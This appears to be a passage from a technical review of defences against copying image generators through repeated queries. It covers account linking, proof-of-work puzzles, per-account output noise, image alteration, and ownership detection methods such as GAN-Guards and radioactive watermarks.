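Payment and network data don't depend on what the user asks for, so they are especially useful to the owner of a random image generator. Anthropic says it traced the accounts in its February report through internet addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. In DeepSeek's case, it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

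An owner who links accounts can apply one cap to the whole group. With a cap of 1,000 images a month per account, fifty accounts can collect 50,000 images in one month. If those accounts use five payment cards and the cap applies to each card instead, collecting the same number takes ten months. The rule will restrict some honest users, such as employees who share a company card, so the owner has to allow exceptions and check them.

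Linking works less well against operators who expect it. The Alibaba campaign used nearly 5,000 accounts and concealed their network and payment traces. Anthropic found and banned them, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network so it can act against all its accounts together, and it can require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse. A small image service could also require proof of identity, but many people won't provide it to get a cartoon of themselves.

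Linking even some of the accounts can be very useful when the queries have content. In one of Khilar's tests, the provider already knew 30% of the colluders and added the 50 accounts whose behaviour matched theirs most closely. This recovered between 96% and 100% of the whole group, in populations where the monitor on its own was unreliable. The result is somewhat optimistic because the test assumed that the provider knew the group's size. The owner of a cartoon filter might be able to match accounts by their uploaded pictures, but requests for random images can be matched only by volume and timing.

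Khilar proposes one more test, for when the provider already suspects a group of accounts. The provider slows that group down in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts become busier in the same weeks. With 12 weeks there are 4,094 possible schedules, leaving out the two in which the group is slowed down always or never. The provider calculates how large the effect would have looked under each schedule. If only 40 schedules would have given an effect at least as large as the one observed, chance would produce such an effect about 1% of the time. This calculation stays valid even if ordinary traffic drifts or the copier has distorted the record of past weeks.

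In simulations that identified about half of the colluders, the test caught every campaign that moved its delayed work to other accounts. A campaign that didn't move the work lost 40% of its queries. The simulations measured how many maths questions the other accounts sent, but an image service could count requests, so this may be the one test of behaviour that works for random images. But honest teams that share work between accounts set it off 82% to 98% of the time, and any innocent customers in the suspected group get slower service. The test also takes a quarter of a year, by which time a copier who needs only 2,000 cartoons will probably have them.

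## Making each query cost more: proof of work and per-account outputs

Instead of capping the number of queries, an owner can make users do extra computation for each one, or give an account less useful answers as it sends more. Researchers have tested both methods on other kinds of model, with good results against some copiers, but apparently not on image generators.

### A puzzle before every answer

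Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, make the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read a classifier's answer. They use HashCash, the type of puzzle behind Bitcoin mining. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer tries different endings until the hash of the whole string starts with k zeros. This takes 2^k tries on average, or about a million for k = 20, and each further zero doubles the work. The server can check the solution by computing one hash.

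The puzzles get harder as an account's queries reveal more. To measure this, Dziedzic and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect what a system returns. A system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given dataset 1) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given dataset 2) + δ

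Smaller values of ε and δ mean less leakage.

For a classifier, the owner can estimate the leakage by splitting the training data into separate parts and training a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on every query. If 250 teachers split 240 to 10 between two classes, a single training example can't change the result, because it affects only one teacher. A vote of 130 to 120 is much less secure. The method adds random noise to the counts, and the chance that this changes the winner is

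½ erfc((n₁ − n₂) / 2σ)

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts, σ is the size of the noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap grows. With σ = 10, the chance is 24% for the close vote and practically zero for the clear one. A query that divides the teachers therefore counts as revealing more. The user never sees the noisy vote, because the service returns the original classifier's answer.

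The owner also estimates the total leakage for an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the gap between that estimate and the account's actual total. Dziedzic and colleagues use the absolute gap, so an honest user with unusually easy pictures would get harder puzzles too.

### Copiers with ordinary pictures hardly notice

The headline result is that copying takes up to 100 times as long, while ordinary users wait at most twice as long. The detailed results vary more than this. The table shows some of them for classifiers of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10's small photos:

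| Target | Who sends the queries | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary user | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | – |
| Digits | Copier with unrelated photos | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| Digits | Copier with pictures of digits | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | – |
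| CIFAR-10 | Copier with other kinds of photo | 9,000 | 148.3 | 23,921 | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Copier with the right kind of photo | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163 | 91.7% |

The puzzles make copying the digit classifier take 289 times as long for a copier who sends unrelated photos, though still less than six hours. A copier who sends pictures of digits waits only 14% longer, the same as an ordinary user, and gets a better copy. The puzzles penalise unusual inputs, which a copier doesn't have to send. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the right pictures may be hard to collect. Portraits aren't hard to collect, though, and Mi and colleagues needed nothing else to copy two commercial cartoon filters.

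The teachers' votes also add to the owner's computing time. For a batch of 64 pictures, it rose from 0.21 to 0.46 seconds for digits and from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds for photos of house numbers.

Splitting the queries among several accounts weakens the defence considerably, because the owner adds up leakage for each account separately. Suppose one account's excess leakage would make its puzzles take 1,000 times as long. If ten accounts each had a tenth of that excess, their puzzles would take only about twice as long, since 1,000^(1/10) is about 2. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting each puzzle's difficulty by how much that query reveals, regardless of the account's history, so that splitting the queries would not make the puzzles easier. They left building and testing this to future work.

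### A random image has no votes to count

Teachers can't vote on the class of a random image that a generator returns, so the owner needs another measure of leakage. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) provide the closest substitute in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*. Under some assumptions about the networks and their training, they prove that n images generated by a GAN trained on m examples are differentially private, with a δ that grows in proportion to n/m for a fixed ε. Publishing n randomly chosen training examples gives the same rate.

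By this measure, every image adds the same amount, whoever requests it, so a puzzle calibrated this way would require the same work for each image. If each puzzle took 10 seconds, a copier with one computer would need 5.6 hours for 2,000 images and 5.8 days for 50,000. The print shop from the earlier example would spend 8.3 hours a month on puzzles for its 3,000 images. A copier with faster hardware would finish sooner, a problem Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge. Extra accounts wouldn't reduce the total work, but an ordinary price per image has the same advantage and also earns the owner money. Puzzles would make more sense for a free service.

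The n/m ratio is also a poor guide to how well someone can copy a generator. Hu and Pang's attacks produced working copies of both the PGGAN face generator, at a ratio of 0.25, and StyleGAN, at 0.016. Lin and colleagues prove that even an attacker with unlimited images gains only a limited advantage in guessing whether a particular photo was in the training set. The bound on this advantage shrinks as m^(−1/4), so it halves when the training set is 16 times as large. The same attacker could still copy the generator very closely, because copying requires learning the overall distribution and not the individual photos.

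An owner could ignore leakage and make the puzzles harder as an account requests more images. Suppose each image requires a puzzle that takes one second at first, and this time doubles after every 1,000 images. One account would need almost 12 days to collect 10,000 images. Ten accounts collecting 1,000 images each would need less than three hours of computing in total.

An image translation service has more to measure because it receives the user's upload. Its owner could train several models on separate parts of the data and require more proof of work for uploads on which their outputs differ. This is untested, and it would probably have the same weakness as the original method, because ordinary portraits would require little work. More recent work such as *Caliber* (2026) controls how much effort extraction takes, but only for services that return scores, and image generators don't return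 them.

### Noise that grows with coverage

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence meant to make extra accounts less useful. It protects image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Customers use these lists to train small models of their own, for example to recognise types of clothing. One customer's pictures usually resemble each other, so their lists fall in a small part of the space of possible outputs. Someone copying the whole encoder has to cover much more of that space.

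B4B divides the output space into 4,096 "buckets" so that similar lists tend to land in the same one. It records the share c of buckets that each account has reached and adds random noise with standard deviation

σ = λ · (e^(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

Dubiński and colleagues set λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8, which makes the noise about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.03 at 60% and 1 at 80%. With noise of about 0.5, a customer's model does no better than guessing. The simulated customers stayed below 30% coverage after 50,000 queries, whereas a copier who sent varied photos reached about 80% after 100,000.

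A copier could use several accounts to keep each account's coverage low, so B4B also changes the outputs differently for each account, for example by shuffling the numbers or applying a secret affine map. This hardly affects honest customers, because their own models learn just as well from the changed outputs. A copier with several accounts has to use queries to learn how to convert the outputs to a common form.

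The table shows how accurately models built on the copied encoder classified CIFAR-10 pictures. The copier sent 100,000 queries in total:

| Defence | Accounts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.1% |
| B4B | 1 | 12.0% |
| B4B | 2 | 39.6% |
| B4B | 3 | 33.9% |
| B4B | 6 | 26.6% |

The defence lowered accuracy for honest customers only from 90.41% to 90.24%. With one account, the copier got a more accurate copy by stopping at 50,000 queries (35.7%) than by continuing, so a second account with its own 50,000 queries added only about four percentage points. The defence was weaker on pictures of clothing, where it reduced the single-account copy's accuracy from 89.0% to 69.6%.

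Dubiński and colleagues report that with ten accounts, merging leaves no usable data. This result depends on the fixed total number of queries. In the two-account test, the copier sent 10,000 queries through both accounts to learn the conversion. Sending 10,000 queries through each of ten accounts would use up the total, but a copier with a larger query budget wouldn't face that limit.

Later attacks raise further doubts about how long such defences will last. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translates the lists of numbers produced by one text encoder into those of another, without any matching examples. For two pairs of encoders, it matched texts correctly 95% and 99% of the time. It was not tested against B4B, whose noise might make the task harder. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to remove the changes that other defences make to an encoder's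 output, which improved copies' accuracy by up to 24.63 percentage points.

### Merging accounts at 162 times the cost of training

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies a similar defence to graph neural networks, which learn from networks of connected items, such as research papers with shared authors. It divides the network into communities of closely connected items and adds more noise as an account's queries reach more communities. On a network of 3,025 papers, the noise cut one copy's accuracy from 87.26% to 31.96%. An honest user who stayed within one community got 87.94% accuracy, compared with 90.04% for the unprotected model on the whole test set.

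As in B4B, each account gets its outputs in a different form. Merging two accounts took about 162 times as much computing as training a model from scratch, and merging 20 took about 1,107 times as much. In hours, the cost looks much smaller:

| Accounts | Hours to merge | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 53.82% |
| 5 | 2.12 | 59.47% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 66.84% |
| 20 | 6.15 | 70.71% |

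These figures imply that training from scratch takes only about 20 seconds. An attacker with any reason to copy such a small model could easily wait six hours. The ratios can't be applied to an image generator such as PGGAN, which took days to train. Nobody has measured how the time needed for merging grows with model size.

More accounts also made this copy better, whereas the copies in B4B's results mostly got worse beyond two accounts. The copier had to query 80% of the available items instead of 25%, and the copy was still worse than one made without the defence. But the improvement with more accounts suggests that a large network of accounts can sometimes help a copier despite per-account outputs.

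*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) raises the further objection that ADAGE needs some query history before it acts, which leaves early queries exposed. A copier with thousands of accounts might send only early queries from each. The main obstacle would then be that each account receives a different form of output, which is possible only for some kinds of output. Where a model returns labels or probabilities, Xu and colleagues suggest scaling the proof of work for each query to the information it leaks, as Dziedzic and colleagues had proposed.

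### Why pictures are harder to disguise

An encoder can return its output numbers in any consistent order, because customers feed them into another model. An image generator's customers want to look at the pictures, and shuffling the pixels would make them useless. The generator's owner can therefore make only small changes, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness, and these barely affect Hu and Pang's basic attack.

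In the earlier brightness example, the target's pictures had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the owner shifts the brightness for each account by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Pictures pooled from many accounts would still have a mean of about 5, and their standard deviation would be √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.06. A copy that learned this pool perfectly would have a fidelity of (2.06 − 2)² = 0.004, which is almost perfect. The shifts would need a standard deviation of 2.24, more than that of the target's pictures, to worsen the fidelity to 1. The copier wouldn't need to work out each account's shift.

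Measuring coverage doesn't help much either when the service returns random images. All customers draw from the same distribution, so coverage depends only on how many images they request. If the images fell evenly into 4,096 buckets, an account with n images would reach a share of about 1 − e^(−n/4,096):

| Account | Images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One of a copier's fifty accounts | 1,000 | 22% |
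| Print shop after one month | 3,000 | 52% |
| Print shop after two months | 6,000 | 77% |

With B4B's settings, the print shop would get heavy noise by the end of the second month, while the copier would collect 50,000 nearly clean images. Real images would fill the buckets less evenly, so coverage would rise more slowly, but the print shop would still get more noise than the copier. The defence would amount to a lifetime query cap that takes effect gradually. Coverage could better distinguish copiers from ordinary users of a cartoon filter, where most people upload only a few faces, but a print shop would still look like a copier.

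Per-account changes are more promising when users choose the latent codes. For a generator trained on standard normal codes, the owner could apply a different secret rotation to each account's codes before generating images. Rotation doesn't change a standard normal distribution, so customers who draw random codes would get the same quality and variety. The same code would produce different images in different accounts, making it harder for a copier to pool code-image pairs from several accounts. Customers would lose only the ability to share codes between accounts. This defence is untested, and it wouldn't stop a copier who ignores the codes, as Hu and Pang's did. It also wouldn't stop someone from copying an affine decoder with 513 queries from one account, because the rotated decoder is just as useful as the original.

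B4B would best suit a private VAE encoder whose customers train their own models on the codes. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on two other types of encoder, so it isn't known how much of a VAE's code space honest customers would cover. Customers who wanted to turn the codes back into pictures couldn't do so with an ordinary decoder, because the codes would be changed differently for each account. The service would have to reverse the change and decode the codes itself, which would give a copier pictures to train on.

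## Altering the returned images, and identifying a copy afterwards

Hu and Pang have tested two kinds of defence on GANs. In the first, the owner alters the images so that a copier learns less from them. In the second, the owner returns unaltered images and looks for copies of the model later. Either could work alongside a query cap.

### Six ways to alter the images

Hu and Pang designed the alterations to worsen a copy's accuracy by giving the copier an incomplete or distorted sample. Two of the alterations change latent codes before the generator runs:

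- With linear interpolation, the service picks two of the user's codes at random and generates pictures from nine codes on the line between them. It repeats this with other pairs until it has as many pictures as the user requested.
- With semantic interpolation, the service turns one code into 12, which produce 12 edited versions of the same face. One is bald, one wears a hat, one smiles, and so on.

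The other four change the finished picture:

- Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 shifts a typical pixel by about 8 levels out of 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1.
- Adversarial noise leads ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to label every face a goldfish.
- A Gaussian filter with a width of 0.4 pixels blurs the picture slightly. Each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours.
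- JPEG compression at quality 85 discards some fine detail.

Semantic interpolation needs the most preparation. For each attribute, such as baldness, the owner trains a network to score generated faces. The owner then takes the codes of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. Moving a code at right angles to that boundary changes the attribute:

z′ = z + 3n

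where n is the direction of the move. If n has length 1, ordinary codes vary along it with a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 3 takes an average face further than about 99.9% of ordinary codes.

### Which alterations held up as queries grew

Hu and Pang tested each alteration on the PGGAN face generator, with copiers who collected between 10,000 and 90,000 images. All six made the copies less accurate. As the copier collected more images, semantic interpolation and Gaussian noise stayed about as effective, while the other four became less effective.

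They don't explain the difference, but for the two interpolation methods there is a plausible reason. PGGAN uses only the direction of a code, and a mixture of two random codes points in a random direction, as each of them does, so every picture from linear interpolation, taken alone, is an ordinary output of the generator. The copier loses only variety, because 10,000 pictures come from 1,112 pairs of codes. At 90,000 pictures there are 10,000 pairs, and the loss matters less. Semantic interpolation produces far too many faces that are bald or wear hats, and a copier who collects more pictures learns those wrong proportions more precisely.

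The four weaker alterations are therefore most useful with a cap, which keeps the number of queries in the range where they still work. Someone who gets around the cap with many accounts would largely escape both defences. If the explanation above is right, linear interpolation multiplies the number of queries a copier needs by nine at most. Using one picture from each pair, a copier would need 450,000 queries to get 50,000 unrelated pictures, which would cost $7,200 at $0.016 each. Semantic interpolation and Gaussian noise are more useful additions to a cap, since they still hamper a copier who has got past it.

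Each of them has a serious drawback. Hu and Pang acknowledge that a copier may be able to remove the noise, but they didn't test this. Part of the measured damage may also be superficial, because a copy trained on grainy pictures produces grainy pictures, and noise raises FID even when the faces underneath are right. In that case, the copier could remove the noise from the copy's output instead of from its training data.

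Semantic interpolation also makes the service worse for customers, since someone who wants pictures of different people gets twelve variations on one face. With either kind of interpolation, a user who sends a particular code doesn't get the matching picture. Neither method suits a cartoon filter, whose customers want their own photo back in a new style. Adversarial noise could be applied there, but in tests by Szyller and colleagues it didn't disrupt the copies.

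### What the quality scores measured

Hu and Pang checked whether customers would notice the alterations by averaging two automatic quality scores, NIQE and PIQE, over 50,000 images. Both rate an image without comparing it to an original, and lower scores are better.

| Alteration | NIQE | PIQE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.87 | 42.66 |
| Linear interpolation | 18.87 | 42.62 |
| Semantic interpolation | 18.87 | 40.04 |
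| Gaussian noise | 18.87 | 23.64 |
| Adversarial noise | 18.87 | 37.91 |
| JPEG compression | 18.87 | 35.99 |
| Gaussian filter | 18.87 | 47.80 |

NIQE isn't a useful measure here, because its score stays the same to two decimal places when noise, blur or baldness is added to the pictures. This is probably because NIQE normally analyses patches of 96 × 96 pixels, and these whole pictures were only 64 × 64.

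PIQE scores do change with the alterations, but they are much better for the noisy pictures than for the clean ones, even though few customers would judge the noisy ones better. The scores therefore don't support Hu and Pang's conclusion that the alterations leave visual quality unharmed, so that conclusion rests on the printed examples. They could have used FID, their measure for everything else, to compare the altered images with the training photos. In his 2023 dissertation, Hu repeats the scores and the claim about visual quality, but in the next chapter he describes the alterations as sacrificing the model's usefulness.

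### Why a copy doesn't inherit the owner's mark

Checking ownership afterwards avoids this trade-off, because customers can get the generator's normal output. The traditional method is a watermark. In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attack*, Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained GANs to respond to a secret trigger input with a picture that contains the owner's mark. They reported that the mark survived attempts to remove it or add a counterfeit.

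This works against someone who steals the generator's files. But someone who copies the generator through queries never sends the trigger, so the copy's training images don't show the marked response and the copy isn't trained to produce it.

Fingerprints have a better chance of identifying a copy. In a method by Yu and colleagues, the owner hides a fingerprint in every training photo. The generator's images then carry it too, and the copier unknowingly trains on them. But the fingerprint makes the owner's generator worse. In Hu and Pang's later tests, a fingerprinted SNGAN had an FID of 26.41, against 20.27 for an unmarked one (lower is better).

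### GAN-Guards: training a classifier to recognise copies

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks against Model Stealing*, propose a method that leaves the generator unmarked. They call it GAN-Guards. It relies on whatever traits a copy picks up from its target and an independently trained GAN lacks. To find those traits, the owner copies their own generator:

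1. Query the target and train a copy on its images.
2. Train an independent GAN of the same design on similar photos that the target never saw.
3. Generate 100,000 images from the target, 100,000 from the copy and 200,000 from the independent GAN.
4. Train a classifier to separate the first two groups from the third.
5. Collect 1,000 images from a suspect generator and run the classifier on each. If it assigns at least 90% of them to the target's family, treat the suspect as stolen.

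The main test used an SNGAN trained on 20,000 face photos as the target. The four suspect models were the stolen original, a new copy made from 50,000 images, and two GANs that were not copied from it. One of these two was trained on different photos, and the other on the target's own photos but from different random starting weights.

GAN-Guards classified all four correctly. It also recognised copies that used PGGAN or StyleGAN, although the owner's classifier was trained only on SNGAN images. According to Hu's dissertation, these copies had fidelity values between 2.56 and 3.13, so they were close imitations.

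The watermark and the fingerprint both identified the stolen original but missed the copy. They also wrongly flagged the honest GAN trained on the target's photos. This false alarm counts less against them because that GAN had been through the same marking process as the target, and a real competitor would have no reason to train on the owner's fingerprinted photos.

Hu and Pang also compared GAN-Guards with a method that uses the target's discriminator. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed this method in *What can Discriminator do?* for an owner who can query a suspect model but can't choose its inputs. If the discriminator can't distinguish the suspect's images from the target's, the suspect is probably stolen. On celebrity faces, the method identified copies with less confidence than GAN-Guards. It also requires a change to the target's training, which left the generator with an FID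 of 44.45, compared with 11.62 for the generator protected by GAN-Guards.

### Copies of copies, and copiers who try to hide

A copier can sell a copy to someone who copies it again. Hu and Pang repeated the copying for four generations, and the confidence of GAN-Guards stayed at almost 100% each time. The fingerprint's score fell with every generation.

Hu and Pang then simulated copiers who know roughly how GAN-Guards works and sacrifice quality to evade it. Some released a version of the copy from earlier in its training. These versions had fidelities from 22 down to 2, and the classifier still assigned more than 98% of their images to the target's family. Others altered the copy's images with noise, blur and compression, much as the owner does in the first defence. The strongest combination lowered the classifier's confidence but did not evade detection, and Hu and Pang consider the resulting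 images almost unusable.

Further training defeats GAN-Guards. After Hu and Pang retrained the suspect models on a new set of face photos, GAN-Guards assigned only 40.10% of the images from the stolen original to the target's family, and 28.00% of those from the copy. The watermark and fingerprint scores were zero. Retraining also defeated GAN-Guards on church images and on a StyleGAN target.

This is a large gap, since a copied generator is a useful starting point for further training. Hu and Pang suggest that it raises the question of where ownership of a GAN ends. They report excellent performance against transfer learning attacks, so the method may still help against a copier who fine-tunes a public generator on a few thousand of the target's images. A query cap is least able to stop this kind of copier.

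### From a match to a remedy

The owner first has to obtain images from the suspect generator. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) assumes that the owner can query the suspect service or gather its images from social networks and elsewhere online. GAN-Guards needs about 1,000 images. Collecting them is easy if the copier runs a public service, but a company that uses the copy only internally may never release an image that the owner can link to it.

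The test must also very rarely flag an honest competitor's generator. Suppose an owner checks 200 face generators, of which two are copies. If the test catches both copies but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, the owner would accuse about two honest companies, and about half the accusations would be wrong.

Hu and Pang's perfect scores can't establish a rate that low. They tested six honest GANs across three of their targets, and finding no errors among six is consistent with a true error rate of up to 39%. Collecting more images from each suspect doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about how much honest generators differ from one another. The six were difficult cases in one respect, as they shared the target's design and had been trained on very similar photos. But a real competitor might use a different design and different data, which could affect the classifier's results unpredictably.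 A convincing test would need hundreds of honest generators.

The owner also needs a legal remedy. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* describes a two-stage process for verifying watermarks, in which the owner gathers evidence by querying the suspect model and then gets access to it through law enforcement. That access may reveal little if the model was copied through queries, because the copier trained new weights that never contained the owner's mark. Records of where the training images came from would be better evidence.

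Hu and Pang say the owner must keep the GAN-Guards classifier secret, but a defendant in court would surely ask to examine it. If its details became public, the next copier could train a generator to fool it.

### Watermarks designed to survive training

Since 2025, several groups have tried to make watermarks that pass from a generator's images into any model trained on them, a property called radioactivity. Nearly all of this work concerns newer types of generator, not GANs.

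In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025), Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues watermarked one model's images, trained a second model on them and looked for the mark in the second model's output. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked images, so a detection rate of 1% means the mark has disappeared.

| First model | Second model | Watermark | Detected in first model's images | Detected in second model's images |
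|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | Latent diffusion | Three existing methods | 100% | 1% |
| Latent diffusion | Pixel diffusion | Tree-Ring | 100% | 80% |
| Pixel diffusion | Pixel diffusion | Recipe | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Autoregressive | Same design | WIAR | 90–97% | 29–38% |

Meintz and colleagues found that in latent diffusion models, the marks disappeared either when the VAE encoded the images or during training on the resulting codes. The marks lasted much better in models that work directly on pixels, as GANs do, but those models generated images of only 32 × 32 pixels.

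WIAR is the researchers' own watermark for autoregressive models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. At each step, a secret rule divides the possible tokens into a green and a red list, and the model slightly favours green ones. The detector counts the green tokens and computes

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and γ is the share on the green list. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels has 680 tokens. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked picture has about 340 green ones, and a picture with 393 passes the threshold of z = 4. The mark didn't survive when the second model had a different design.

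Detection in about a third of the images can be enough to identify a copy, because an owner can test many images. Among 1,000 images, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10 from an unrelated model and roughly 290 to 380 from a model trained on WIAR's images. Yet WIAR would fail the 90% rule that Hu and Pang applied to every method. Their verdict on fingerprints may therefore be too harsh, since the gradual decline over several generations implies that some of the first copy's images still carried the fingerprint.

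*BitMark* (2025) reports reliable detection after fine-tuning for another kind of autoregressive model. *HMARK* (2025) describes a watermark for diffusion models that should survive training and also identify the owner. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) addresses whether a suspect model learned from a particular generator's images, as GAN-Guards does, but for newer generators such as Stable Diffusion.

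The strongest result for diffusion models so far comes from Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*. They mix a fixed secret pattern A into the random noise η from which each picture starts:

η′ = √(1 − α) η + √α A

With α = 0.5, the average FID rose only from 17.90 to 18.96. When other models were trained on the marked images, the mark was found in 52.30% to 96.76% of their pictures, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The lowest figure came from fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model.

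An owner could try the same formula on a GAN's latent codes, but nobody seems to have done so, and it might work badly. Any two codes would share about half their content, and because a GAN's code determines the whole image, all the faces might look related. This is less of a problem in a diffusion model, where the user's text still determines what the picture shows.

SERUM can also give each account its own mark. Kociszewski and colleagues trained detectors for 135 patterns and gave each user a different pair, which allows for 9,045 users. They traced 99.79% of unaltered pictures to the right user. A service with a query cap could use these marks to find which accounts supplied the images for a copy. But they tested the tracing only on pictures straight from the generator. A copier with fifty accounts would train on a mixture of up to 100 patterns, and no one has shown that an owner could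 read each account's mark in the copy's output.
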